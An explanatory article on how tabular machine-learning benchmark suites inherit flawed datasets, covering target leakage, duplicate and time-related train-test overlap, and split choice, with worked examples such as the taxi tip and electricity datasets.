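# Dataset curation failures in machine learning benchmark suites: outdated data, leakage, licensing and unrepresentative tasks

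## How datasets enter a benchmark suite

A benchmark suite is a fixed collection of datasets and tasks on which researchers compare machine learning methods. Researchers usually support a new method by showing that it predicts better than existing methods on average across the collection. Most suites for tabular data (data in rows and columns) contain between a few dozen and a few hundred datasets. Almost all of these datasets were originally collected for purposes other than testing machine learning. A botanist, a bank or a government office collected the data, somebody uploaded them to a repository (a public site that hosts datasets), and a researcher assembling a suite found them there, often years later.

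### Features, targets and splits

The most popular dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, one of the oldest dataset-sharing sites, describes 150 iris flowers. Each row describes one flower. Four columns give the length and width of its sepals and petals. These are the features, the inputs a model uses to make a prediction. A fifth column gives the species, which is the target the model must predict. The target's value in a row is called that row's label. Predicting a category, such as a species, is called classification, and predicting a number, such as a house price, is called regression.

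The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes the origins of the Iris dataset. The botanist Edgar Anderson gathered most of the irises in a single day, and the statistician Ronald Fisher published the measurements in 1936 to demonstrate a statistical technique. David Aha, a PhD student, started the UCI repository in 1987. Tens of thousands of researchers have since used the Iris data, most of them to test methods rather than to study flowers. Using well-known public data shows that they did not make up the data to suit the method, and good results on many datasets from different fields suggest that the method is general.

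A model can memorise the rows it learns from, so its score on those rows means little. Researchers therefore split the rows into three sets. They train the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose its settings (such as how deep a decision tree may grow), and report its score on the test set. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) used 70 per cent of the rows for training, 9 per cent for validation and 21 per cent for testing, and capped the training set at 10,000 rows. *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues, 2023) used the ten train-test splits that the repository OpenML supplies with each dataset, and took a validation set from each training set. Both papers used random splits, which are sound if future cases will resemble a random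 draw from the same pool. Researchers call such a task IID (independent and identically distributed).

### Ranking methods over many datasets

Raw scores do not average well across datasets, because an accuracy of 95 per cent may be poor on one and out of reach on another. One remedy is to rank the methods on each dataset and average the ranks. Another is to rescale each score to (score − low) / (top − low), where "top" is the best result on that dataset and "low" a weak one, and then average the rescaled scores. Grinsztajn and colleagues set "low" to the 10th percentile of results for classification and the median for regression, because a single failed model would stretch the scale if "low" were the worst result.

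McElfresh and colleagues ranked 19 methods on 98 datasets. CatBoost came first with an average rank of 5.50. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees and are the standard strong baseline on tabular data. TabPFN came second at 5.89. It is a tabular foundation model, which is pretrained on many tables and then predicts on a new table without retraining. XGBoost, which also uses gradient-boosted trees, was third. Nearly every method came first on at least one dataset and last on another. On the 57 smallest datasets, those with at most 1,250 rows, TabPFN led with an average rank of 4.88 and XGBoost dropped to seventh. The choice of datasets in a suite can therefore change how the same methods rank.

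There is some evidence that model rankings hold up on new test data. *Datasets* describes an experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image benchmarks, following the original recipes as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new images, by about as much as scores had risen in five years of progress, but the order of the models hardly changed. The experiment doesn't show whether an order established on flawed tables would hold on good ones, because the new test sets copied the old procedure and any faults it had.

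### The route of one dataset

The Iris dataset is too small for most current suites, but a dataset called electricity has spread further. It records prices and demand in the New South Wales electricity market in the late 1990s, with one row per half hour. The target is whether the price is above or below its average over the previous 24 hours. Michael Harries described the dataset in a 1999 technical report, and it was later added to OpenML as dataset 151.

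An OpenML task combines a dataset with a choice of target and ready-made splits, and an OpenML suite is a list of tasks. In *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100*, Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017) picked 100 classification tasks from the thousands of datasets on the site. A dataset needed between 500 and 100,000 rows, at most 5,000 features, at least two classes, and a smallest class more than one twentieth the size of the largest. The Electricity dataset easily met these criteria, with 45,312 rows, eight features and two classes in a ratio of 0.74. A script can check them all without anyone looking at what the columns mean.

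The list also had exclusions that are harder to enforce because they require some knowledge of the data, such as a ban on datasets whose rows come in groups. OpenML's documentation page *Benchmarking* acknowledges that OpenML100 contains several datasets that are too easy and some that are really time-series problems, and it recommends the suite's successor, OpenML-CC18.

Grinsztajn and colleagues included Electricity in their collection even though it is a half-hourly market record and they had a rule against time series. They uploaded two altered copies to OpenML, as datasets 44120 and 44156. To balance the classes, they cut the larger one down to the size of the smaller, which reduced the dataset from 45,312 rows to 38,474. They also removed a feature from one copy because that copy belongs to a part of the collection that admits only numerical columns.

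They also tested for difficulty, dropping a dataset if logistic regression, a linear model, came within 5 per cent of both a neural network and a gradient-boosted tree model, all on default settings. The Electricity dataset may have passed this test for the wrong reason. Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) note in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* that rows close in time are related, and that the date column, in the form the benchmarks use, favours trees. Trees can split the dates into short periods, which a linear model cannot do, and the resulting performance gap can be mistaken for difficulty.

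McElfresh and colleagues then included the electricity dataset in their suite, TabZilla. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) also included it among the 300 datasets of TALENT, which they compiled in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets*. They removed columns such as "id" and "timestamp" from their datasets, but their entry for electricity still has all eight features, so the date evidently stayed in.

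### The main tabular suites

The oldest suite in common use is PMLB, the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. *PMLB* (Olson, La Cava and colleagues, 2017) compiled it from UCI, Kaggle and other existing collections, and excluded datasets with missing values because many methods cannot handle them. *PMLB v1.0* (Romano, Le and colleagues, 2020) extended the suite to regression. OpenML-CC18 dates from 2018 and has 72 datasets, according to *Enhancing Classifier Evaluation* (2025). The AutoML Benchmark, described in *AMLB* (Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues, 2022), was designed for the narrower purpose of comparing AutoML systems, which select and tune models automatically.

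| Suite | Date | Size | Main selection rules | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMLB | 2017; regression by 2020 | 165 classification datasets at first | Already in a public collection; no missing values | Olson and colleagues |
| OpenML-CC18 | 2018 | 72 classification datasets | 500 to 100,000 rows; at most 5,000 features; no artificial data; no perfect score for a decision tree | OpenML |
| AutoML Benchmark | 2019; enlarged 2022 | 71 classification and 33 regression tasks | Hard enough to separate systems; realistic; varied in subject; IID; free to use on OpenML | Gijsbers and colleagues |
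| Grinsztajn et al. collection | 2022 | 45 datasets | At least 3,000 rows and 4 features; mixed kinds of columns; IID; a clear gap between linear and stronger models | Grinsztajn and colleagues |
| TabZilla | 2023 | 36 classification datasets out of 176 | The "hardest": no simple baseline wins and most methods miss the top score | McElfresh and colleagues |
| TALENT | 2024 | 200 classification and 100 regression datasets | At least 500 rows and 5 features; at most 20 per cent missing values; no accuracy above 99 per cent for a simple neural network | Ye and colleagues |

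Most of these suites exclude easy datasets, but their curators disagree about what easy means. CC18 excludes a dataset if a decision tree gets every test row right. Grinsztajn and colleagues object that datasets differ in the best score any method could reach. If noise in the data limits every method to 70 per cent, a linear model that scores 69 per cent is nearly as good as possible, but a test for perfect scores would not exclude the dataset. Their own rule would exclude it, though it makes the choice of datasets depend on how a few particular models perform.

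TabZilla's choice of datasets depends even more on model results, so any weakness in how the experimenters tuned their models can affect which datasets it includes. Tschalzev and colleagues reran two of the methods on its 36 datasets, trying 100 settings for each instead of at most 30 and rotating through five validation sets instead of using one. In their comparison, a simple neural network's average rank improved from 10.79 in the published results to 2.1, ahead of all 18 methods from the original study. Every model they tried was right on all the test rows of monks-problems-2, a supposedly hard dataset. They consider TabZilla careful work, but better tuning might well have led to a different selection of datasets.

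Later suites reuse datasets from earlier ones. Gijsbers and colleagues drew on previous AutoML papers, competitions and benchmark suites, and kept one dataset, airlines, that breaks their own criteria, "for historical reasons". They left out some of CC18's six datasets about software defects because including them all would have tilted the benchmark towards that subject. McElfresh and colleagues used datasets from both CC18 and the AutoML Benchmark, which they described as go-to standards because of their rigorous selection criteria. Both teams therefore relied to some degree on checks that earlier curators had made largely by rule.

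### What gets lost on the way

The first information lost is usually which columns to leave out. A table may contain row numbers, or a second target recorded alongside the first. OpenML lets an uploader mark such columns as "ignore", but Tschalzev and colleagues found the marks absent or incomplete on many datasets. A person reading the description might notice the problem, but a program that downloads several hundred tables will feed every unmarked column to the model.

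Preprocessing also leaves few traces. Olson and colleagues replaced text categories with numbers, so that "Low", "Medium" and "High" became 0, 1 and 2, and renamed every target "class". All 165 datasets can therefore be loaded with the same few lines of code, but a reader can't tell from a file what the model is predicting. Romano and colleagues later added files that give each dataset's original address and purpose and describe its features. On OpenML, a table of New York taxi rides already had its start and end times split into days, hours and minutes when it entered the Grinsztajn et al. collection. When Tschalzev and colleagues restored an obvious feature, the duration of the ride, the comparison between trees and neural networks reversed.

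Sometimes a dataset's task type changes. Ye and colleagues found 22 datasets labeled as regression whose targets had only two distinct values, and changed them back to classification.

Errors can also enter when a dataset is copied and stay for decades. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, point out that several versions of the iris data circulate with different measurements for the same flowers, so published scores on them are not strictly comparable. Their other example is German Credit, a table of bank customers that UCI has hosted since 1994. Its documentation scrambles or misdescribes the codes of eight columns. For example, customers listed as home owners were renting. Ulrike Grömping worked out the right codes from old papers and donated a corrected dataset under a new name in 2019, but the 1994 version has remained in wide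 use.

### Version numbers on OpenML

On OpenML, a higher version number only means that somebody later uploaded another dataset under the same name. Version 2 might correct version 1, or it might be a copy that a student processed for a course project. OpenML does not separate raw from processed uploads, and it is rarely possible to tell them apart from the descriptions.

Tschalzev and colleagues blame OpenML's version numbering for several wrong choices in the Grinsztajn et al. collection, though in their appendix they say only that they suspect it misled the curators. One example is seattlecrime6, a table of crimes in Seattle. (The collection's July 2022 list does not include it, but the version they tested does.) The collection uses a processed copy, in which the task is to predict a column named "Reported time". No description explains what the column measures, and its values differ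 greatly from those of the corresponding column in the raw data. A model can still learn to predict it and get scores that look normal, but the task no longer corresponds to anything a person would want to know. The processing also turned the hour and minute of each event into plain numbers, although models would have done better with them as categories. Tschalzev and colleagues propose that OpenML link each processed copy to its raw source.

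This route can produce four kinds of failure. Because suites copy from older suites, a dataset can stay in use long after the world it describes has changed. If a feature gives away the target, or test rows closely match training rows, a method can earn its rank partly by exploiting the flaw. Sites copy datasets from one another and lose the owner's licence, or copy them when the licence never allowed it. Filters for size and difficulty select tasks that are convenient to run, whether or not anyone needs to solve them.

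## Features that reveal the target

Target leakage occurs when a dataset includes a feature that contains or encodes the target and that nobody would know when making a real prediction. Curators usually assemble a benchmark table after the outcome is known, so the table mixes columns from before and after the outcome, often with nothing to tell them apart. A model can score well by relying on such a feature, but it will do worse in practice, where the feature is still blank.

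A feature is a leak if its value would not be known when the prediction is made, regardless of how strongly it predicts the target. *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of public loan data, keeps the estimate of default risk that the lending platform Bondora makes when it issues a loan. A lender has that estimate when deciding on the loan and can use it. Public loan tables often also record money recovered after a default. That column is a leak even if it predicts default only weakly, because its value is not known until after the borrower has defaulted.

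### A taxi total that contains the tip

Suppose a New York taxi fare is $10.00, taxes and surcharges add $1.30, and the passenger pays $13.56 by card. The tip is therefore $13.56 − $10.00 − $1.30 = $2.26. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission publishes each of these amounts in a separate column, so a model that receives the other three can predict the tip by subtraction, without learning anything about passengers. But the total is known only after the passenger has chosen the tip, when the prediction is no longer useful.

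The Grinsztajn et al. collection includes a dataset of this kind, nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016. It has 581,835 card-paid rides from December 2016, and the target is the tip. The MaRDI portal's *nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016* entry describes an earlier version, uploaded to OpenML in 2020. Its uploader marked the total as a column to ignore and explained that it would give away the target. OpenML's *nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016* (2022) page describes a copy made for the collection. The page repeats the explanation word for word, but the "ignore" field is empty and the total is among the inputs.

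The leak was only partial because the 2020 uploader had also deleted the fare and the trip distance to make the pick-up and drop-off zones matter more. Without the fare, no model could do the full subtraction, but the total still helped, presumably because larger totals tend to include larger tips.

### The other five leaks

Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) had already inspected older benchmarks in *TabReD* and found leaks in three more of the collection's datasets: sulfur, visualizing_soil and SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance. Tschalzev and colleagues added the taxi rides, Brazilian_houses and medical_charges to the list and tried to repair all six datasets.

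The sulfur dataset has two related targets, and one of them was included in the inputs. Tschalzev and colleagues removed it, which left a harder but usable task.

In visualizing_soil, the curators had chosen the wrong column as the target, and it could be predicted almost perfectly from the remaining columns. The repaired version restores the original target and uses the mistaken one as a categorical input. Tschalzev and colleagues suspect that something else is wrong with the repaired version, because tree-based models beat neural networks on it by an unusually wide margin.

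The SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance dataset records how long a graphics chip takes to multiply two matrices. It has four target columns, and the benchmark used three of them as inputs for predicting the fourth. Rubachev and colleagues trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and found that it used no other feature. That result alone doesn't show that the other features are useless, since a model gains little from them when it can copy a near-identical answer. But when Tschalzev and colleagues removed the three columns, no model did noticeably better than guessing the average. They advise against using the dataset for prediction at all.

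Brazilian_houses lists homes for rent. The target is a total amount in Brazilian reais, and the inputs included the rent, the property tax and the fire insurance. Tschalzev and colleagues removed these three columns. Their list of removed columns does not include hoa_(BRL), a fourth charge in OpenML's column list that is presumably a homeowners' association fee. If that column stayed in, the inputs still reveal part of the total.

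The target of medical_charges is the average total payment for a hospital stay covered by Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. OpenML lists only three features for the benchmark's copy: the number of discharges, the average charges and the average amount that Medicare paid. Tschalzev and colleagues count all three as parts of the target, which is obvious for Medicare's payment but less so for the number of discharges. Removing them leaves no features, so they declared the dataset unusable.

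OpenML's original upload of the same hospital data has 11 inputs, including the diagnosis group, the hospital and the state. Predicting the cost of a stay from the diagnosis and the hospital would be a sensible task. The collection's curators simplified their datasets by removing categorical columns with many different values, which is probably why the useful columns were lost and the payment columns stayed.

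### Scores with and without the leaks

To measure the effect of the leaks, Tschalzev and colleagues ran four models on each dataset before and after the repair. Two, LightGBM and XGBoost, use gradient-boosted trees. The other two were a simple neural network and TabM, a newer design that works like an ensemble of 32 networks. The researchers split the data as the original benchmark did and repeated the procedure 15 times with different random seeds. Each time, they tried 100 settings per model, the first 20 at random and the other 80 guided by earlier results, and kept the setting with the best validation score.

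The table shows the average test scores as R², the share of the target's variation that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the target's mean scores 0. The table leaves out medical_charges because there was nothing to run after the repair.

| Dataset | LightGBM | XGBoost | Simple neural network | TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nyc-taxi-green-dec-2016 | 0.57 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.20 | 0.51 → 0.22 | 0.55 → 0.23 |
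| sulfur | 0.84 → 0.56 | 0.88 → 0.59 | 0.79 → 0.50 | 0.79 → 0.60 |
| visualizing_soil | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.92 |
| SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance | 1.00 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 0.01 |
| Brazilian_houses | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.99 → 0.84 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Every model scored higher with the leak than without it, but the gains were unequal and often changed the models' ranking. On sulfur, XGBoost had a clear lead before the repair, but TabM matched it afterwards. On Brazilian_houses, the two neural networks were slightly ahead before the repair, and afterwards the four models were too close to separate. One plausible reason is that the leaky version rewards a model for adding up columns, which a neural network can do smoothly but a tree has to approximate in steps.

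Small differences near a perfect score can also distort a benchmark's result. On the leaky SGEMM data, the best and worst of the four models differed by 0.0003. An average of ranks counts that difference as much as a large one. Rescaling scores as Grinsztajn and colleagues do doesn't solve the problem, because for regression their method stretches the gap between the median and the best result to fill the whole scale, however small the gap is.

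After the repairs, neural networks performed best on the taxi data and trees performed best on visualizing_soil, while the other three datasets had no clear winner. Tschalzev and colleagues compared the models one dataset at a time and did not recalculate the ranking for the whole collection. Their experiment therefore shows that conclusions about single datasets were wrong, but it doesn't overturn the collection's main finding that trees beat neural networks.

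The taxi ranking changed a second time when Tschalzev and colleagues gave every model the ride's duration, with the leak still removed. LightGBM rose from 0.20 to 0.62 and XGBoost from 0.20 to 0.61, while TabM reached 0.58 and the simple neural network 0.57. The tree-based models led again, and all four models scored better than they had with the leak.

The ride's duration is a fair feature if the prediction is made at the end of the ride, just before the passenger pays, because the driver knows the duration by then. A model that makes its prediction at the start could use neither the duration nor the drop-off columns. The dataset doesn't specify when the prediction is made.

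### How to find a leak

Tschalzev and colleagues suggest starting with datasets on which every model scores close to perfect. This check would have exposed visualizing_soil, SGEMM_GPU_kernel_performance and Brazilian_houses. It would have missed sulfur, where the leaky scores of 0.79 to 0.88 look like good ordinary results, and the taxi data, where they look mediocre. Suites that exclude datasets for being too easy already apply a rough version of this check, so the leaks that remain in them are more likely to be partial. The check can also flag datasets without a leaking feature, because some tasks are easy and others have test rows that closely resemble training rows, which is a different fault.

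Another check measures how well each feature predicts the target on its own. For a yes-or-no target, a common measure is the AUC. In loan data, it is the probability that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted has a higher value for the feature than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of either 0 or 1 means the feature separates the two groups perfectly.

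Liashkov and colleagues once relied on this check, dropping any column with an AUC above 0.95. They later tested the rule on data from Bondora, where 31 columns are filled in only after the outcome, and it removed just one of them. A model trained on the other 30 predicted default with an AUC of 1.000, while a model restricted to the 46 columns available at the time of the application reached 0.768. Leaks can combine when, for example, one column reveals some of the defaults and another reveals the rest.

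The AUC of a single column can also miss a pattern within it. A dataset of loans backed by the US Small Business Administration (SBA) includes each loan's term in months, which a bank would seem to know from the start. Liashkov and colleagues found that only 3.6 per cent of loans defaulted when the term was a multiple of 12, compared with 87.7 per cent of other loans. Banks usually lend for whole years, so the column presumably records how long each loan actually ran, and a term that isn't a whole number of years suggests the loan ended early. The term had an AUC of 0.881, and a column recording only whether it was a multiple of 12 had an AUC of 0.932. Both are below a limit of 0.95, so it would not flag them. A stricter limit would catch them but might also remove legitimate features that predict well.

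Blank cells can reveal the target too. In a dataset that Liashkov and colleagues call uz_fintech, the column Score_point is blank for exactly the borrowers who defaulted, so a model that treats "missing" as a value can predict default from that column alone. To check for this, a curator can replace each column with a yes-or-no record of whether the cell is blank and test how well it predicts the target. The curator still has to judge whether a predictive column is a flaw, because missing values can be legitimate evidence. In one of the Polish bankruptcy datasets in PaMIR, missing values in one column help to predict which companies fail, and Liashkov and colleagues accept this as a genuine property of the data.

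The check finds nothing if someone has already filled in the blanks, for example with the column's average. A model may still distinguish the filled cells, because they all hold the same unusual number. Suites that accept only tables without missing values have this problem if an earlier uploader filled in the blanks.

Reading the source documentation is the most direct method and would have caught the taxi leak within a minute. It works when the documentation explains each column, but many uploads have no explanation and some have a wrong one. Even a column with a clear name can mislead, as the SBA loan term column shows.

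Reading is also slow. *Beyond IID* (2026) considered 1,128 datasets for its benchmark, BeyondArena, and admitted 142. People verified every result, and two or more curators reviewed about half of the selected datasets. The curators also tried giving parts of the work to AI agents, with limited success.

### The PaMIR audit

After their statistical rule failed on Bondora, Liashkov and colleagues replaced it with a "day-zero" rule, which removes any column whose value the lender could not have known when scoring the application, regardless of how well the column predicts. The rule removed all 31 late columns from the Bondora table. It also removed the term and two columns derived from it in the SBA loans.

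The curators applied the rule to public datasets about loans, credit cards and company bankruptcies. The October 2026 release of PaMIR includes 19 of them, with 1.24 million rows in total. The software downloads each original file rather than a finished table, removes the listed columns and checks that the result matches a stored record of what the table should contain. Anyone can therefore see which columns the curators removed and dispute those choices.

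The day-zero rule depends on someone judging every column correctly, so Liashkov and colleagues added eight automatic checks to catch mistakes. Several look for the patterns already described: a single column that separates the groups, a number whose divisibility reveals the outcome, or blanks that do the same. Others look for a file sorted by outcome, a column of row identifiers, or a category that consists almost entirely of defaults. One check confirms that no column on the removal list is still in the data, and another scans the raw file before any columns are removed.

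A check that never flags anything may be broken, so Liashkov and colleagues rebuild the leak that each check is meant to catch and confirm that the check flags it. They reconstruct the SBA loan term for the divisibility check and Score_point for the blank-cell check. They also run cases that should not be flagged, such as the Polish column, whose blanks do not reveal the target. If a curator loosens a threshold too far or breaks the code, a test will fail.

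These tests show that the checks catch the kinds of leaks the curators have already met, but not how many unfamiliar leaks remain. For instance, the divisibility check tries only 12, 6 and 10. Apart from the comparison with the removal list, the checks examine one column at a time, so they would miss a group of individually weak columns like Bondora's if nobody had put them on the list. The automatic runs cover only the seven datasets from outside Kaggle. The other 12 get the same tests only on computers that already have a copy.

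Liashkov and colleagues rejected seven datasets:

| Dataset | Reason for rejection |
|---|---|
| uz_fintech | A feature gives away the label |
| sba_foia | A feature gives away the label |
| hmeq | A rule generated the label |
| mortgage | Somebody had shuffled each column separately, so the features no longer belong to the outcomes beside them |
| heloc | Licence or competition rules forbid PaMIR's use of the data |
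| thomas | Licence or competition rules forbid PaMIR's use of the data |
| home_credit | Licence or competition rules forbid PaMIR's use of the data |

Only the first three datasets have a label that a model could recover without learning anything about credit. Removing a column does not help if the label came from a rule, because the task is then to rediscover the rule. The seven rejections out of 26 cannot be used to estimate how common leaks are in public credit data, because three were for legal reasons, some admitted datasets had leaks until the curators removed them, and PaMIR keeps no record of candidates that failed its basic entry requirements.

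Other studies use some of the rejected datasets. According to Liashkov and colleagues, BeyondArena included hmeq until September 2026, when its curators retired it after finding clusters of near-duplicate rows, as well as quirks in number formatting and missing values that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.953. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) also uses hmeq. It compares 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets and finds tabular foundation models strongest on average. The study also includes thomas and Home Credit, which PaMIR rejected for legal reasons. The problems with hmeq affect one dataset in 14, so they are unlikely to change the average result much.

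The name home_credit is ambiguous because Home Credit, a consumer lender, supplied data for Kaggle competitions in 2018 and 2024, and PaMIR does not name the competition. Liashkov and colleagues say the dataset they rejected is also in BeyondArena. The BeyondArena task splits loan applications at 1 May 2020, so it must use the 2024 data. Rubachev and colleagues also use a Home Credit dataset with dates, which has 1.5 million rows. The 2024 data are therefore the likelier match for PaMIR's rejected dataset, though Liashkov and colleagues may have matched the datasets by lender rather than by competition.

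## Overlap between training and test data through duplicates, groups and time

A table can leak test answers through its rows even when none of its features leak them. Train-test overlap occurs when the test set contains rows identical or closely related to training rows. A random split produces this overlap when a table contains duplicates, several rows about the same person or object, or rows recorded close together in time. A model can then score well by memorizing training rows, which won't help it predict new cases.

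Overlap between training and test data seems to be more common than target leakage. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 11 of the 100 datasets they inspected from earlier benchmarks. Three were target leaks, and in the other eight, a random split put related rows in both the training and test sets.

### Duplicate rows

The compass dataset has 16,644 rows about people released from custody, and the task is to predict whether the police will arrest them again. Rubachev and colleagues report that it appears to contain many duplicates and that TabR does far better on it than other models. TabR is a retrieval-based neural network that looks up the most similar training rows before it makes a prediction. If a test row has a duplicate in the training set, TabR finds it and can copy the label.

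A random split often puts copies of the same row in both the training and test sets. Suppose 70 per cent of rows go into training. If a test row has one other copy in the table, the probability that the copy is in the training set is 70 per cent. If it has three other copies, the probability that at least one is in the training set is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent.

The effect on a model's score depends on three quantities. Let d be the share of test rows that have a duplicate in the training set, a the model's accuracy on new rows, and m its accuracy on the duplicates. Then:

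observed accuracy = (1 − d)a + d·m

Suppose 5 per cent of the rows in a test set are duplicates of training rows. A model that memorises its training data gets all of the duplicates right and 80 per cent of the new rows, so its observed accuracy is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.81. A second model learns general patterns and gets 80.5 per cent of both kinds of row right, so its observed accuracy is 0.805. The memorising model scores higher even though it is less accurate on new rows, which are the only ones that matter in use.

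Duplicates overstate accuracy by d(m − a), the observed accuracy minus a. This is one percentage point for the memorising model and zero for the other. In this example, the two models swap ranks once duplicates exceed 2.5 per cent of the test set. Even a small share of duplicates matters because the differences in accuracy between good models are also small.

A curator can remove repeated rows before splitting, or report accuracy only on the unduplicated test rows. But identical rows are not always copies of one record. The compass table has only 17 simple features, so two different people could easily share all their values. If future cases will match past ones equally often, it is legitimate to predict from the outcome of an earlier match. Such matches can also have different labels, which keeps m below 1. The curator can't tell from the values alone whether two rows describe one person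 or two, and so needs a record number or the original source.

### Rows about the same person or object

Rows can also be related without being identical. The 7,608 rows of eye_movements are grouped by assignment number. Rubachev and colleagues note that some models can predict the target perfectly from that number, including MLP-PLR, a simple neural network with a richer encoding of numerical features. A random split puts rows from each assignment in both the training and test sets, so the model only has to memorize the answer for each number. This would not help it predict answers for new assignments, which would have new numbers.

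The Gesture Phase dataset has 9,873 rows taken from seven videos of three people. The task is to tell which phase of a gesture a person is in. With a random split, every person and every video is likely to appear in training, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would do on a new person, or even on a new video of the same person. Later researchers used random splits even though the paper that introduced the dataset had mentioned that testing on a person from the training data affects the score.

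Deleting the identifier column doesn't always prevent leakage. In the artificial-characters dataset, each row describes one line segment of a drawn capital letter, and the task is to name the letter. One feature gives the diagonal of the smallest rectangle enclosing the whole drawing, so it has the same value for every segment. A model can use this number to match a test segment to training segments from the same drawing and copy their letter. The column looks like an ordinary measurement, and a script that removes columns named "id" would leave it in.

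### Rows close in time

Bike_Sharing_Demand covers a bicycle hire scheme in 2011 and 2012. The task is to use the date, time and weather to predict how many bikes are in use. With a random split, a model can estimate demand at 3 p.m. from training rows for 2 p.m. and 4 p.m. the same day, but a company forecasting demand for 3 p.m. wouldn't have the 4 p.m. figure yet.

The half-hourly electricity data have the same problem. If a random split puts 80 per cent of rows in the training set, a test row has a 96 per cent chance of having at least one of its two adjacent half hours there. Adjacent half hours presumably often have the same label. Rubachev and colleagues report that retrieval models such as TabR can reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on this dataset with a random split.

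Facebook Comments Volume combines two kinds of overlap. It has 197,080 rows, and the task is to predict how many comments a post will receive within a set period. The same post appears at several different times, so a random split can put one snapshot in the training set and another in the test set. The performance of TabR, a retrieval model, improved sharply on this dataset too. An unusually large lead for a retrieval model is therefore a reason to look for related rows, though some retrieval models also do well on data without such overlap.

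### Choosing a split to match the use

The usual remedies are to split the data by time or by group instead of at random. In a temporal split, every test row is later than every training row. A grouped split keeps all rows from one entity, such as a patient or a hospital, together in either the training set or the test set. Neither is always better than a random split, because the right choice depends on what the model is for.

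*Beyond IID* illustrates this with two analysts, Alice and Bob, who have the same table of transactions. Alice wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up. The transactions she needs to classify come from the same historical pool as her training data, so a random split is right for her, and a temporal split would understate how well her model will work. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens. He will train on past transactions and apply the model to future ones, so he needs a temporal split, because a random split would overstate his model's performance.

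Strictly, a random split requires only that the training and test rows are exchangeable, meaning that swapping rows between the two sets would not change their joint distribution. Although the term IID implies independence, the rows can be related to one another, as Alice's transactions may well be.

Grouped splits suit tasks where all rows of a group share a label, such as when a bank uses a customer's transactions to judge whether that customer is a fraudster. They also suit tasks where each row has its own label but the model must work for a new source, such as a hospital that contributed no training data.

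Some data have both group and time structure, and a split that accounts for one may not account for the other. After a temporal split of Bob's table, the same customers can still appear in both the training and test sets. That is fine if Bob will mostly see returning customers, but it would overstate the performance of a model meant for new ones.

For each temporal dataset in BeyondArena, the curators first decided how far ahead the application needs to predict. They tested on a period of that length, then moved the cut-off between training and test data back to create more splits. They didn't use splits that left less than half of the data for training.

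Splitting data by time or group requires a column that records the time or group. Rubachev and colleagues judged that 53 of the datasets they found otherwise sound could have changed during collection, but only 15 had timestamps. Some suites strip out dates and identifiers, which prevents users from making a better split and may leave the overlap in place.

### The dispute over electricity

Rubachev and colleagues list the electricity dataset as leaky. Tschalzev and colleagues reply that random splits are not necessarily wrong for such data. They argue that a random split creates a different task, in which a model fills in missing labels in a time series from the labels on either side. Someone repairing an incomplete historical record might need to do this, and could legitimately use later rows.

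Tschalzev and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the date column, which is usually encoded as a number, a form that favours tree-based models. When they encoded each date as a category instead, all four models came close to a perfect score. They concede that the task may therefore be too trivial for some evaluation purposes.

Their reply justifies the random split, but it doesn't resolve the problems with the usual benchmark result. A high score under a random split shows that a model can fill gaps in the data, but it is no reason to expect that the model can forecast prices. Encoding the dates sensibly also removes most of the difference between the models. The dataset still includes its dates, so a researcher interested in forecasting can use a temporal split instead.

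Tschalzev and colleagues do not extend this defence to artificial-characters or Gesture Phase. They see no clear way to repair either dataset for use with random splits and recommend against using them that way.

### How the split changes a comparison

Rubachev and colleagues compared temporal and random splits on the eight industrial datasets in their benchmark, TabReD. For each dataset, they made three temporal splits by sliding a window along the data, and three random splits with training, validation, and test sets of the same sizes. They tested XGBoost, a simple neural network, MLP-PLR, and a version of TabR, and averaged the results over 15 random seeds and the three splits of each type.

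Scores were generally worse on the temporal splits. XGBoost's advantage over the neural networks also shrank on six of the eight datasets, most visibly against MLP-PLR. On random splits, TabR beat the simple neural network on two datasets and XGBoost on a third, but it lost this advantage on temporal splits. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that tree-based models may be less robust to change, and may do better on random splits partly by exploiting rows close in time.

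The experiment doesn't separate those two explanations. Under a random split, the training data contains near neighbours of the test rows and also covers the test period more generally, and either could help a model. XGBoost remained one of the strongest models on TabReD's temporal splits, although its lead was smaller.

*Beyond IID* similarly tested six kinds of model on two grouped datasets, musk and sat11_hand_algo_runtime, with both grouped and random splits. In musk, several rows describe different shapes of the same molecule, and almost every model had zero error with random splits. Random splits also made sat11_hand_algo_runtime, which concerns the running times of programs that solve logic problems, much easier but not trivial.

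The order of the models changed as well. *Beyond IID* measures this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.60 for musk and 0.49 for sat11_hand_algo_runtime. Ignoring ties, roughly one pair of models in five swapped places on musk and one in four on the other dataset. Nearly all errors on musk were zero under random splits, so much of the order there is probably due to chance. The test shows that the distortion can be this large, but two datasets are too few to establish how large it usually is.

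### The choice of validation rows

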